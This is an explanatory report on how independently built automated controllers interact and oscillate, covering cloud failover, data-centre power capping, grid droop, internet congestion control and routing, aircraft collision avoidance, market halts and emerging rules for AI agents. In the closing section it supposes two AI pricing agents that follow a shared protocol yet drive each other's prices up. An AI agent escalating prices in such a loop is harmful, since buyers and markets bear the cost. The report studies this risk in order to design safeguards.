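Opening a loop is often easier in software than in a chemical plant. An engineer can hold the number of servers constant for an hour if there is enough spare capacity. In October 2025, AWS's engineers in effect opened a loop by switching off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. In a market, a seller can freeze its own prices but not a rival's. A trading halt opens every loop at once, so it can stop a runaway without showing which programs caused it.

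### Machine-learning methods

Cloud researchers have developed many programs that search for the root cause of a failure. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) uses the RCAEval benchmark to compare 21 of them, along with nine methods for discovering causal links. It warns that success on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems. Many standard causal-discovery methods also assume that causes never form a loop, which rules out feedback between controllers.

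Industrial tests also focus on individual faults. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) identifies the sensors behind unusual behavior in blast furnaces and checks the results against faults that experts had labeled. *OperAItor* (2026) uses AI agents to help run a simulated chemical process. Its statistical monitor confirmed a pump failure, a loss of cooling and a sensor error within two minutes each. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradually failing valve, because the pressure first had to move far enough from normal. The paper cautions that these examples don't establish perfect detection across all the faults it considers.

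*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) gives language models evidence from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant, and asks them to choose a diagnosis. The six options are normal operation and five faults, including a sticking cooling-water valve, but none is an interaction between controllers.

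## Which designs damp reactions between controllers?

An engineer who has found the loops behind an oscillation can weaken them in several ways, each with a drawback. These are easy to compare in the two-server model based on Ford's cloud example. When company A's load balancer and company B's speed controller each have a gain of 1.2, the imbalance reverses and grows by 40% every minute.

| Change | Effect on the pair | Cost |
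|---|---|---|
| Lower each gain to 0.5 | imbalance disappears in one minute | either program alone removes only half an imbalance a minute |
| Ignore imbalances below 5 points | small swings stop, larger ones still grow | small imbalances remain |
| Wait five minutes between actions | swing grows by 40% every five minutes | a new imbalance may wait five minutes |
| Limit each program to 5 points at a time | swing stops growing at about 5 points either way but never dies out | together they need five minutes to remove a 50-point imbalance |
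| Skip half of all turns at random | swing dies out, with occasional bursts of growth | neither program acts in a quarter of the minutes |
| Let B act only every ten minutes | A removes the swing between B's turns | if A is off, an imbalance may wait ten minutes |

Lower gains, random timing and time-scale separation make this pair stable. A waiting time only slows the growth, and a rate limit only keeps the swing small. With random timing, the share of turns each program must skip depends on its number of neighbors. In a group of ten such programs, each would have to skip about 93% of its turns.

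### Thresholds, waits, limits and hard stops

*Dynamo* (Wu, Deng and colleagues) describes a system that Facebook developed and deployed in its data centers over three years. It slows servers down when they are about to overload a circuit breaker. A controller typically starts cutting power at 99% of the breaker's limit and aims for 5% below the limit. It lifts the cut only when power falls below a still lower level. This gap, called hysteresis, prevents the controller from lifting a cut that it would immediately have to impose again.

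The drawback is that restrictions last longer than necessary. In one case in Virginia, a load test pushed several hundred web servers over the upper threshold at about 11:15 a.m., and the controller's cap brought their power down within about six seconds. The test ended at 11:45, but the cap stayed on until about noon, when the power fell below the lowest threshold.

Waiting between actions gives each one time to take effect. Facebook's servers need about two seconds to settle after receiving a new power limit, so the lowest-level controllers take readings every three seconds. Qu and colleagues warn that very short monitoring intervals are likely to make an autoscaler oscillate. But the wait can't be too long. An overload of about 5% can trip the breaker on one of Facebook's main switchboards in as little as two minutes, so a five-minute cooldown there would be too long to prevent it.

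A recent rate limit is AWS's planned "velocity control", which would cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover like the one in October 2025. AWS's account gives no figure, but suppose the limit were 5% of capacity a minute. A two-minute false alarm would then remove 10% of capacity instead of a whole zone. But if one of three zones really failed, the load balancer would take nearly seven minutes to stop using it. AWS also planned to limit new work for the system that distributes network settings, based on the length of its queue.

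The most drastic design is a hard stop that hands control to a person. Its designer has to consider what the system will do while nobody is controlling it. If a Dynamo controller can't read the power of more than 20% of its servers, it takes no action and alerts an operator. This avoids unnecessary power cuts based on an inaccurate total, but no automatic control at that level protects the breaker until the operator responds. Stopping a repricing program is safer because the price stays where it is.

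### Why smoothing can cause a swing

Averaging several readings looks like an obvious way to calm a controller, but it makes the controller respond partly to old information. In the two-server model, if every program acts on the average of its last m readings, the imbalance dies out only if the total gain K satisfies

0 < K < 2m sin²(π / (2m))

| Readings averaged | Limit on total gain |
|---|---|
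| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.49 |

Two programs with gains of 0.6 each have a total gain of 1.2. They are stable if both use only the latest reading or average three readings, but their swings grow if both average five. Even a single program with a gain of 1 is unstable when it averages five readings.

Smoothing helps against random measurement errors. Averaging five independent readings reduces the typical error by about 55%. But if the fluctuations come from a neighboring controller, averaging more readings may make them worse. Lowering the gain at the same time avoids this but slows the response.

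### Droop

Power engineers have a simple way for generators to share work without communicating. It avoids the conflict that arises when two generators, A and B, each have an integrating controller set to hold exactly 50 Hz. If A's sensor reads 0.01 Hz too low, the two work against each other, like the heater and cooler with mismatched sensors. A keeps raising its output and B keeps lowering its own until one reaches a limit.

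With *droop*, each generator's target frequency falls slightly as its output rises. For two 100-megawatt generators, the rule might be

target frequency = 51 − 0.02 × output in megawatts

If demand is 100 megawatts, each generator supplies 50 megawatts and has a target of 50 Hz. The sensor error now has little effect, with A supplying 50.25 megawatts and B 49.75. If demand rises by 20 megawatts, each generator supplies 10 more, because both respond to the same fall in frequency.

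Droop also makes the frequency settle 0.2 Hz lower. A slower controller can later raise both targets to bring it back to 50 Hz. Engineers could reduce the change in frequency by making the droop smaller, but sensor errors would then make the outputs differ more. With a droop of 0.002 Hz per megawatt, the same error would make the outputs differ by 5 megawatts. At 0.0002 Hz per megawatt, they would differ by 50 megawatts, with A supplying 75 and B supplying 25.

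With a smaller droop, these generators change their output more for a given change in frequency, so their gain is higher. The grid-forming inverters that Vorobev and colleagues simulated instead adjust their frequency in response to output, so a larger droop gives them a higher gain. This fits the finding that more placements were unstable at 5% droop than at 4%.

Data centers could use droop too. *Fast Frequency Response Potential of Data Centers through Workload Modulation* (2025) considers a 20-megawatt data center whose servers cut their demand by 1 megawatt for each 0.1 Hz fall in grid frequency. Batteries respond within hundreds of milliseconds. A slower scheduler then gradually reduces the computing work to sustain the response and let the batteries recharge.

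Supporting the grid in this way can greatly reduce how much computing a data center does. *OpenG2G* (2026) simulated AI data centers that respond to voltage problems by changing how many requests they process together. On a standard test network with 13 connection points, droop control reduced voltage violations by 93%, but the data centers produced 22% less text. On a network with 34 points, it reduced violations by 46% and text output by 15%. A more complex optimizing controller reduced violations on the larger network by 82% and text output by 5%.

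### Five power managers in one data center

Data centers also have controllers that limit or reduce power use. *No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) tested what happens when five kinds of power manager then on the market run together.

| Manager | What it does | Interval (simulation steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency controller | matches a processor's clock speed to its workload | 1 |
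| Server manager | slows a server that exceeds its power budget | 5 |
| Enclosure manager | divides a power budget among servers in one enclosure | 25 |
| Group manager | divides a budget across a rack or data center | 50 |
| Virtual machine controller | moves work onto fewer servers and turns off the rest | 500 |

The efficiency controller and the server manager both set the processor's clock speed. If a server uses too much power, the server manager lowers the clock speed. The processor is then busy for a larger share of the time, so the efficiency controller raises the clock speed again.

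The virtual machine controller can cause a slower runaway. When the other managers slow a server to save power, the server completes less work, and the virtual machine controller may wrongly count the drop as spare capacity. It then moves more work to that server, which leads to more slowing.

The researchers simulated 180 servers using 180 workload records from real servers at nine companies. They ran the simulation with two server models, Blade A and Server B, and compared the results with those without power management. The standard power budgets were 10% below the maximum for a server, 15% for an enclosure and 20% for the whole group. The tightest budgets were 20%, 25% and 30% below.

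| Server model and budgets | Managers | Power saved | Performance lost | Server budget violations | Enclosure budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A, standard | independent | 72% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| Blade A, standard | coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Blade A, tightest | independent | 73% | 13% | 28% | 11% |
| Blade A, tightest | coordinated | 46% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Server B, standard | independent | about 60% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
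| Server B, standard | coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Server B, tightest | independent | 61% | 17% | 7% | 23% |
| Server B, tightest | coordinated | 48% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

The independent managers saved more power than the coordinated ones in every case, but they also reduced performance more. With the tightest budgets on Blade A, they broke the server limits far more often. But with the standard budgets on Server B, the coordinated managers broke the server limits more often.

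Most of the recorded servers were only 15% to 50% busy, which made conflicts less severe, so the researchers also ran an uncoordinated efficiency controller and server manager on one real server in their laboratory. Under sustained heavy load, the server overheated and went into thermal failover. Two of the five managers were therefore enough to cause a failure, though the study gives no temperatures or timings for this test.

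### Adjusting a neighbor's set point

The researchers stopped the server manager and the efficiency controller from issuing contradictory commands by letting only the efficiency controller change the clock speed. When a server exceeds its power budget, the server manager raises the efficiency controller's target for how busy the processor should be. Suppose a processor has enough work to keep it 60% busy at 1,000 megahertz. With a target of 75%, the efficiency controller sets the speed to 800 megahertz. If the server manager raises the target to 90%, the efficiency controller lowers the speed to about 667 megahertz, which uses less power.

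Changing a set point can also change the maximum gain at which the loop is stable. The study includes a proof that the efficiency controller converges if its gain setting is below 1 divided by the target. That limit is 1.33 at a target of 75% and falls toward 1 as the target approaches 100%. The study's setting of 0.8 is below the limit for any target the server manager sets within that range.

The enclosure and group managers similarly send power budgets to the levels below. Each server manager uses the smallest budget that applies. The virtual machine controller also receives the budgets, along with reports of any violations, and it corrects its workload figures for clock speed. For example, a processor that is 100% busy at 533 megahertz does about half the work of one that is 100% busy at 1,000 megahertz.

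Partial coordination can be worse than none. When the virtual machine controller ignored the power budgets, Blade A's servers broke their limits 23% of the time by the study's measure, compared with 8% when all the managers were independent. Another variant, which apparently applied the lowest requested clock speed, had no violations, but performance losses were 13% on Blade A and 19% on Server B.

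This design needs less shared information than a central controller, but each maker has to let other programs change its controller's set point. The simulation discarded any work a server could not finish in time. In a real data center, some of that work would queue and add to the later load, so the study may underestimate the effects of slowing servers.

Facebook's system uses a similar remedy on a much larger scale than earlier studies of coordinated power management, which Wu and colleagues criticize for relying on simulations or fewer than ten servers. In an example Wu and colleagues give, a device with a limit of 300 kilowatts supplies two groups of servers, each with a planned maximum of 150 kilowatts. If one group uses 190 kilowatts and the other 130, the total is 20 kilowatts over the limit. The upper controller then gives the first group a temporary limit of 170 kilowatts, and that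 group's own controller decides which servers to slow.

In Dynamo, the lower controller acts every three seconds and the upper one every nine, so that the lower one can settle first. Wu and colleagues report that Dynamo prevented 18 potential power outages in six months. This is good evidence that the system works in production, but the figure is for power capping as a whole and doesn't show how many outages independent controllers would have prevented.

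### Two energy savers that use more energy

In *Integrating Adaptive Components* (2007), Heo, Henriksson and colleagues combined a policy that switched off unneeded servers with one that lowered processors' voltage and speed. Each policy saved energy alone, but together they increased energy consumption.

For example, suppose each running server uses 60 watts at any speed, plus an amount that is 40 watts at full speed and falls with the cube of the speed. Ten servers at full speed use 1,000 watts. If one policy halves their speed, requests take longer, so the other policy turns on ten more servers. Twenty servers at half speed can do the same work, but they use 1,300 watts.

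One design replaces the separate decisions with a shared module that chooses both the number of servers and their speeds. On a test system of 17 servers running a standard online-shop workload, the module cut energy use by more than 50% when the load was not high, while keeping response times acceptable. However, the makers of both controllers have to let the module control their settings.

Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, explains how an engineer can look for such conflicts on paper. The engineer draws an arrow from each quantity to those it affects, marking it positive if the two quantities move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite ones. Multiplying the signs around a loop shows whether its feedback is positive or negative.

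One of Abdelzaher's examples combines a program that slows underused processors with another that admits fewer requests when responses are slow. Slowing a processor delays responses, so the second program admits fewer requests. The processor then has even less to do, and the first program slows it again. Two of the four effects in this loop are negative, so the product of their signs is positive. The loop therefore reinforces itself, and throughput keeps falling.

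A negative combined loop doesn't guarantee that a pair of controllers is safe, because the signs show the direction of each response but not its size or delay. Abdelzaher classed the combined loop of Heo and colleagues' two energy savers as potentially unstable even though it was negative.

More recent experiments have found similar conflicts outside data centers. *PACIFISTA* (2024) ran two programs on a real Open RAN testbed, one to maximize a network slice's throughput and the other to save energy. Running both cut throughput by about 50% compared with running the first alone, yet used more network resources than running the second alone. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) proposes fast rules that detect conflicts by checking performance against promised service levels. It used simulation to compare ways of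 resolving such conflicts, so its results are weaker evidence of how a live network would behave.

### When damping designs fail together

Equal cooldowns can synchronize controllers that used to act at different times. The two programs in Ford's example usually act at different times, but suppose both have a five-minute cooldown and a sudden surge triggers them together. They both wait five minutes and act together again, so they overcorrect every time. Choosing each wait at random between four and six minutes would tend to separate their actions.

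Time-scale separation can disappear when someone replaces a neighboring system. Dynamo's nine-second interval is long enough because the servers settle about two seconds after receiving a new power limit. If new servers took ten seconds to settle, the upper controller would measure the power and act again before the previous change had finished.

A damper tuned to one frequency may also fail to damp an oscillation at another. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a June 2022 incident on the grid of Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia. The controls of a data center's backup power supply became unstable at 10 to 11 Hz, and the disturbance developed into a sustained oscillation at 14.7 Hz. A narrow filter set to 11 Hz would have done little to damp the later oscillation. In a 2023 incident, power electronics in a data center cycled once a second and repeatedly excited an 11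 Hz oscillation natural to the grid. The same equipment might cause no trouble on a grid with a different natural frequency.

A controller may also need to suppress its own site's swings while responding to those from the grid. If it measures only total power, it can't always tell them apart. *Data Center Oscillation Isolation and Grid Support* (2026) tested this in two simulated power systems. Controllers that used only power measurements met both requirements at none of the 13 operating points, while controllers with additional measurements met both at all 13. Even with those measurements, certain conditions limit how well a controller can isolate swings across all frequencies. Stronger damping in one frequency band may therefore leave less in another, where the next neighbor's swings might fall.

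## What rules can bind controllers built by different makers?

A damping design helps only if neighboring controllers don't undo its effect. One owner can coordinate all its controllers, as Facebook does in its data centers, but separate makers need a shared rule. That rule's value depends on what it specifies, who checks it and why a maker would comply. Internet congestion control is one of the longest-running examples of such a rule, because computers running different software have shared links for decades without a central manager.

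### Two senders on one link

A congestion-control algorithm sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, without information about how many other senders share the link or how much the link can carry. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, looked for a rule that would share the link fairly even if each sender received only a signal of whether the link was overloaded.

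One recommended rule is for each sender to raise its rate by a fixed amount while the link has room and cut it by a fixed percentage when the link is overloaded. Suppose a link can carry 100 units, and senders A and B start at 70 and 10. Each adds 5 units a round until the total exceeds 100, and then both halve their rates.

| Moment | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Before the first cut | 85 | 25 | 60 |
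| After the first cut | 42.5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Before the second cut | 67.5 | 37.5 | 30 |
| After the second cut | 33.75 | 18.75 | 15 |

Adding equal amounts leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, and each cut halves it, so after six cuts the gap is below 1 unit. If both senders subtracted a fixed amount instead, the gap would stay at 60. If they used percentages for increases as well as cuts, A would always send seven times as much as B.

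The total keeps swinging between about half the link's capacity and slightly more than all of it. But the senders don't need to know how many neighbors they have, as they would to choose a safe gain. The overshoot does grow with the number of senders, since 20 of them adding 5 units each would add 100 units a round.

Chiu and Jain assumed that all senders receive the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call this a well-known unrealistic assumption in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. In the example, if only B received the first overload signal, the gap would grow from 60 to 72.5.

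The equal shares also depend on both senders following the rule. If A cut its rate by only 10% each time, it would eventually send five times as much as B just before each cut. The link would still work, so A's owner would have little reason to change.

### How BBR took more than its share

Reno and CUBIC, two older congestion-control algorithms, speed up until the queue at the busiest link overflows and packets are lost. This keeps the queue long and delays everyone's traffic. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which instead estimates the link's bandwidth and the round-trip time and tries to keep the queue short. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that BBR now carries about 40% of internet traffic.

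BBR's first version could take far more than an equal share of a link's bandwidth. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, by Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, describes one BBR sender taking about 40% of a link it shared with 16 CUBIC senders. An equal share would have been about 6%, and the CUBIC senders averaged less than 4% each.

Once every eight round trips, BBR tries sending 25% faster. If the queue is already full, this causes packet losses for every connection sharing it. The older algorithms respond by slowing down. BBR's first version ignored the losses, and because more of its data got through, it raised its estimate of the available bandwidth. It repeated this until it reached its cap on unacknowledged data in the network. Google had included the cap only as a safety mechanism for late acknowledgments.

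The cap is twice the estimated bandwidth times the estimated round-trip time. Suppose the queue holds q packets and the older senders have a share p of the link. BBR measures the round-trip time by briefly sending almost nothing, so only the other senders' pq packets are then in the queue. If nearly all the delay comes from queueing, the cap is

2 × (1 − p) × pq

BBR's packets take up (1 − p)q of the full queue. BBR stops gaining share when this equals the cap, which happens when p is one-half. The number of older senders doesn't appear in the calculation, so one BBR sender gets half the link whether it has one competitor or 16. Its pauses to measure the round-trip time reduce its average share to about 40%. When the researchers doubled the cap, BBR's share converged to 75%, as the calculation predicts.

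An early Google presentation suggested that BBR left CUBIC a generous share of the bandwidth. Ware and Mukerjee's team reproduced Google's result but found it depended on how long the test lasted. With a very long queue, BBR can take minutes to reach its final share, so a four-minute average made BBR look less aggressive than it was.

### What internet engineers ask of new algorithms

In March 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, replaced its 2007 guidance with *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Duke and Fairhurst. Developers who want the IETF to publish an algorithm must test it against the existing standard ones, check whether it can starve other traffic, and make sure it slows down if all feedback stops. They must also consider how short transfers affect long ones.

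An experimental algorithm should not be anyone's default. Operators should use it only where they are measuring its effects and can switch it off. The guidance sets no general limit on how much harm is acceptable. It also doesn't require a new algorithm to share capacity equally with Reno or CUBIC, because strict equality could preserve the older algorithms' faults, including the long queues they cause.

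The IETF can refuse to publish an algorithm but can't stop a company from using it. CUBIC was Linux's default, and was used for a significant fraction of internet connections, before anyone submitted a description to the IETF. BBR also spread without IETF approval.

Outside researchers have done much of the checking. Ware, Zhang and colleagues write in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (2026) that unfairness was one reason Google developed later versions of BBR. The third version, which all Google sites already use, must now coexist better with CUBIC before the IETF will standardize it.

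One measure of harm is zero when the older senders get an equal share and higher when they get less. In a test of five CUBIC senders and one BBR sender, harm fell from 0.68 with BBR's first version to 0.09 with its third. But the third version brought little improvement on fast links with long delays. In another test, a long CUBIC transfer took about as long to recover from four short transfers using BBR's third version as from four using the first.

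The researchers also built HarmGen, a program that searches for the network conditions in which two algorithms interact worst. It tests a set of conditions, keeps the most harmful, and combines and changes them for the next round. In a trial with two older algorithms, HarmGen used 300 experiments to find harm only moderately below the worst cases from a sweep of 3,500 experiments.

Such testing is possible because BBR's code is public, but Duke and Fairhurst note that many widely used algorithms for live audio and video have incomplete public specifications. Updates are another difficulty. Sarpkaya and colleagues confirmed that the earlier model predicts the first version of BBR well, but found that existing models don't reliably predict the third version.

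### Stable routes without shared plans

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to advertise the destinations they can reach to neighboring networks. Each network chooses among the routes it receives according to its operator's private preferences.

These preferences can conflict. Suppose networks 1 and 2 each have a direct link to network 0, but each prefers to reach it through the other. If both start with the direct route and update at the same time, both switch to the indirect one. Now neither can reach network 0 through the other, so both switch back, and the cycle repeats. If they update in turn, one takes the indirect route, the other keeps the direct one, and neither switches again.

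A central registry of preferences could look for such conflicts. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, point out that many operators would not want to reveal their preferences. Checking them all is also an NP-complete problem, and a combination that passed could still fail after a link broke. They propose conditions that each network can meet without seeing the others' preferences:

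- A network prefers a route through a customer, which pays it for service, to one through a provider, which it pays, or a peer, with which it exchanges traffic for free.
- It passes routes learned from providers and peers only to its customers.
- No network is directly or indirectly a provider to its own provider.

If all the networks meet these conditions, their routes settle from any starting point, whatever order they update in. The proof starts at the destination and works upward from customers to providers. Each network's best customer route depends only on networks below it, which have already settled. The proof then works back down through the networks that have no customer route. A network's choice can never return through its neighbors and make it choose again. In the example, networks 1 and 2 are both providers of network 0, so both must prefer the direct route, which removes the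 cycle.

The guarantee still holds if any network or link fails, so the system has the integrity that some pairs of controllers lack. But one network that breaks the rule can be enough to make routing unstable. In Gao and Rexford's example of three networks around a destination, one network prefers a provider's route to a customer's, and the routes may never settle.

Networks have a financial reason to comply, because they don't pay their customers to carry traffic. A registry could also check the third condition from a list of who pays whom, without seeing anyone's detailed preferences.

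Cittadini, Di Battista and colleagues call compliance with the Gao-Rexford conditions perhaps the most realistic explanation of why internet routing is stable (*Assigning AS Relationships to Satisfy the Gao-Rexford Conditions*). That stability comes mainly from ordinary business practice, since Gao and Rexford based their conditions on what operators were already doing.

### Which aircraft climbs?

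When two aircraft are on a collision course, there are only seconds to send them in different directions. Each aircraft's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft, and the two units coordinate by radio so that one tells its pilot to climb and the other tells its pilot to descend. If both units select the same direction at once, the one in the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. Without this rule, two identical units could keep switching direction together.

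TCAS collision-avoidance units repeat their calculations once a second, according to a presentation by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The United States has required TCAS since 1994 on civilian turbine-engined aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers.

On July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had working TCAS collision-avoidance units, which told the DHL crew to descend and the Bashkirian crew to climb. But an air traffic controller had told the Bashkirian crew to descend, and they did. The coordination between the units failed because the air traffic controller, who was not part of it, was also directing one of the aircraft.

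FlightGlobal reported that both crews had followed their own countries' procedures. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) quoted an official who said that no international standard dealt with such a conflict. DW quoted a manager at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, who said that pilots should follow TCAS and that Russia would have received training guidance saying so in 1997. A Russian transport official replied that the European training rules did not specify which instruction had priority.

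The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over air traffic control, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japan had asked for the same change after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001.

A priority rule still needs a fallback for when somebody breaks it. In 2004 engineers proposed better TCAS logic for reversing an instruction if the other aircraft doesn't follow its own. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) says its researchers and an FAA test center were assigned to evaluate the change. They use simulations designed to find the system's performance limits. The Flight Safety Foundation says TCAS version 7.1 added reversal logic for a "vertical chase", in which one aircraft's maneuver defeats the other's attempt to avoid it.

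Equipment makers have much less freedom in aviation than on the internet. The research organization MITRE developed the common decision logic, so testers have only a few versions to pair with one another. Shared logic would be hard to introduce in markets where companies compete on the decisions their controllers make.

### Grid codes and the 50.2 Hz rule

Grid codes usually specify how equipment must respond to voltage and frequency at its terminals but let manufacturers write their own software. Manufacturers comply because grid operators can refuse to connect uncertified equipment. But if a code specifies a bad response, it can make every certified device dangerous at once.

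Germany used to require small solar inverters to disconnect immediately if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. High frequency means too much generation, so disconnecting one rooftop system helps slightly. By the end of 2011, however, Germany had about 25,000 megawatts of solar capacity. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses of generation. On a sunny day, the inverters could have turned a modest surplus into a shortage much larger than that reserve.

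The replacement rule makes inverters reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz. If 10,000 megawatts of solar power were operating, a rise to 50.3 Hz would cut output by 400 megawatts, whereas the old rule would have cut all 10,000. The new rule is a form of droop, with a limited gain instead of a sudden jump. New equipment could follow the new rule, but a 2012 ordinance also required changes to more than 300,000 existing solar systems.

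American rules changed similarly. The 2003 version of IEEE 1547, the standard for connecting small generators to local grids, required them to disconnect promptly when voltage or frequency was abnormal. The 2018 version requires them to stay connected through specified disturbances and to be able to help control voltage and frequency. The European Union's 2016 code for generators also requires them to reduce output gradually when frequency is high.

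Spain's regulator revised its voltage rules in June 2025, after the Iberian blackout, so that renewable plants could control voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor. The change should weaken the feedback loop between rising voltage and disconnections, but it adds many controllers, and someone still has to calculate safe settings for the whole area.

Rules for data centers are newer. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires sites that use at least 75 megawatts and connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut their demand in an emergency. This helps during power shortages but doesn't prevent data centers from disconnecting too readily. ERCOT separately proposed requiring large electronic loads to stay connected through specified voltage dips. A test with only one dip would miss the counters that disconnected data centers in Virginia after three dips.

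Certification normally tests one device or site at a time, so it can miss problems that depend on location, such as those in the simulation of ten inverters. Requiring passivity would cover some combinations of devices, but many useful converters would fail the requirement.

### Price bands, halts and kill switches

An exchange can enforce a price limit without the cooperation of the firms that write trading programs. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses in individual shares and later replaced them with moving price bands. For the largest companies' shares, trades usually must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

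Bands can prevent trades at absurd prices, but many simultaneous halts cause other problems. On August 24, 2015, trading halted nearly 1,300 times in 471 US shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper. With so many securities halted, traders couldn't do this reliably.

A halt can also become part of the feedback loop. In January 2016 China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the market fell 7%. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market had other reasons to fall, so this doesn't show how much of the selling the rules caused.

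Since 2011, the US Market Access Rule has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Since 2018, European Union rules have required trading firms to test and monitor their algorithms and to have a *kill function* that cancels all outstanding orders. The US futures regulator proposed detailed testing rules in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 in favor of general principles.

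Two accidents show how such controls can fail or limit an error. In August 2012 faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US rule was already in force, but regulators found Knight's controls inadequate. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and about $1.4 billion was sold before the trader canceled the rest.

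Both accidents began in a single firm, so they are good evidence for order limits and kill switches but little evidence about how firms' programs react to each other. A firm can test its program on recorded prices, but those prices won't respond to its trades. It also can't test against its competitors' programs, which are secret. A kill switch works only if someone can tell which program to stop, and in a crash like the one in 2010, every firm's program may be working as designed.

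### Rules for AI agents

Several of these rules work with very little information about how a controller makes decisions.

| Setting | What others can learn | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Internet links | whether the link is overloaded | each sender's algorithm |
| Internet routing | the routes a network offers | its order of preference |
| Aircraft | which direction each unit has chosen | little, because the logic is shared |
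| Power grids | the response at a device's terminals | its control software |

Interfaces for AI agents also reveal little about how the agents work, but so far they mainly cover communication. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in April 2025, lets agents from different makers describe their skills and exchange tasks without revealing their memory, tools or reasoning. It sets the format of messages but doesn't limit how strongly an agent may react to them, so two pricing agents could follow the protocol and still drive each other's prices up.

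*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes a broader set of tools, including identities that link agents to the people responsible for them, ways for agents to make binding commitments, and systems for reporting incidents and undoing agents' actions. Identities would make it easier to find the programs in a feedback loop, and undoing their actions could limit the damage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards that covers security, identity and interoperability.

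A serious objection is that no body has the job of testing combinations of agents. Certifying each agent alone would repeat the mistake of testing each bookseller's program against a fixed price. The IETF doesn't test every combination either, but outside researchers can run BBR's public code on their own networks. Agents are harder to test because of their randomness and unannounced changes to their models.

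A search like HarmGen's would be possible but would take many runs. If each pair of agents needed 300 experiments, each run 20 times, the 45 pairs among ten agents would require 270,000 runs, before counting groups of three or more. Changing one agent's model would mean repeating a fifth of those runs.

A marketplace could avoid much of this work by limiting agents' actions, as exchanges do with price bands. For example, it could reject any price more than three times what the item last sold for. This limit would have stopped the two booksellers early without anyone seeing their rules. It could also block a fair price for a rare book that had not sold in years.
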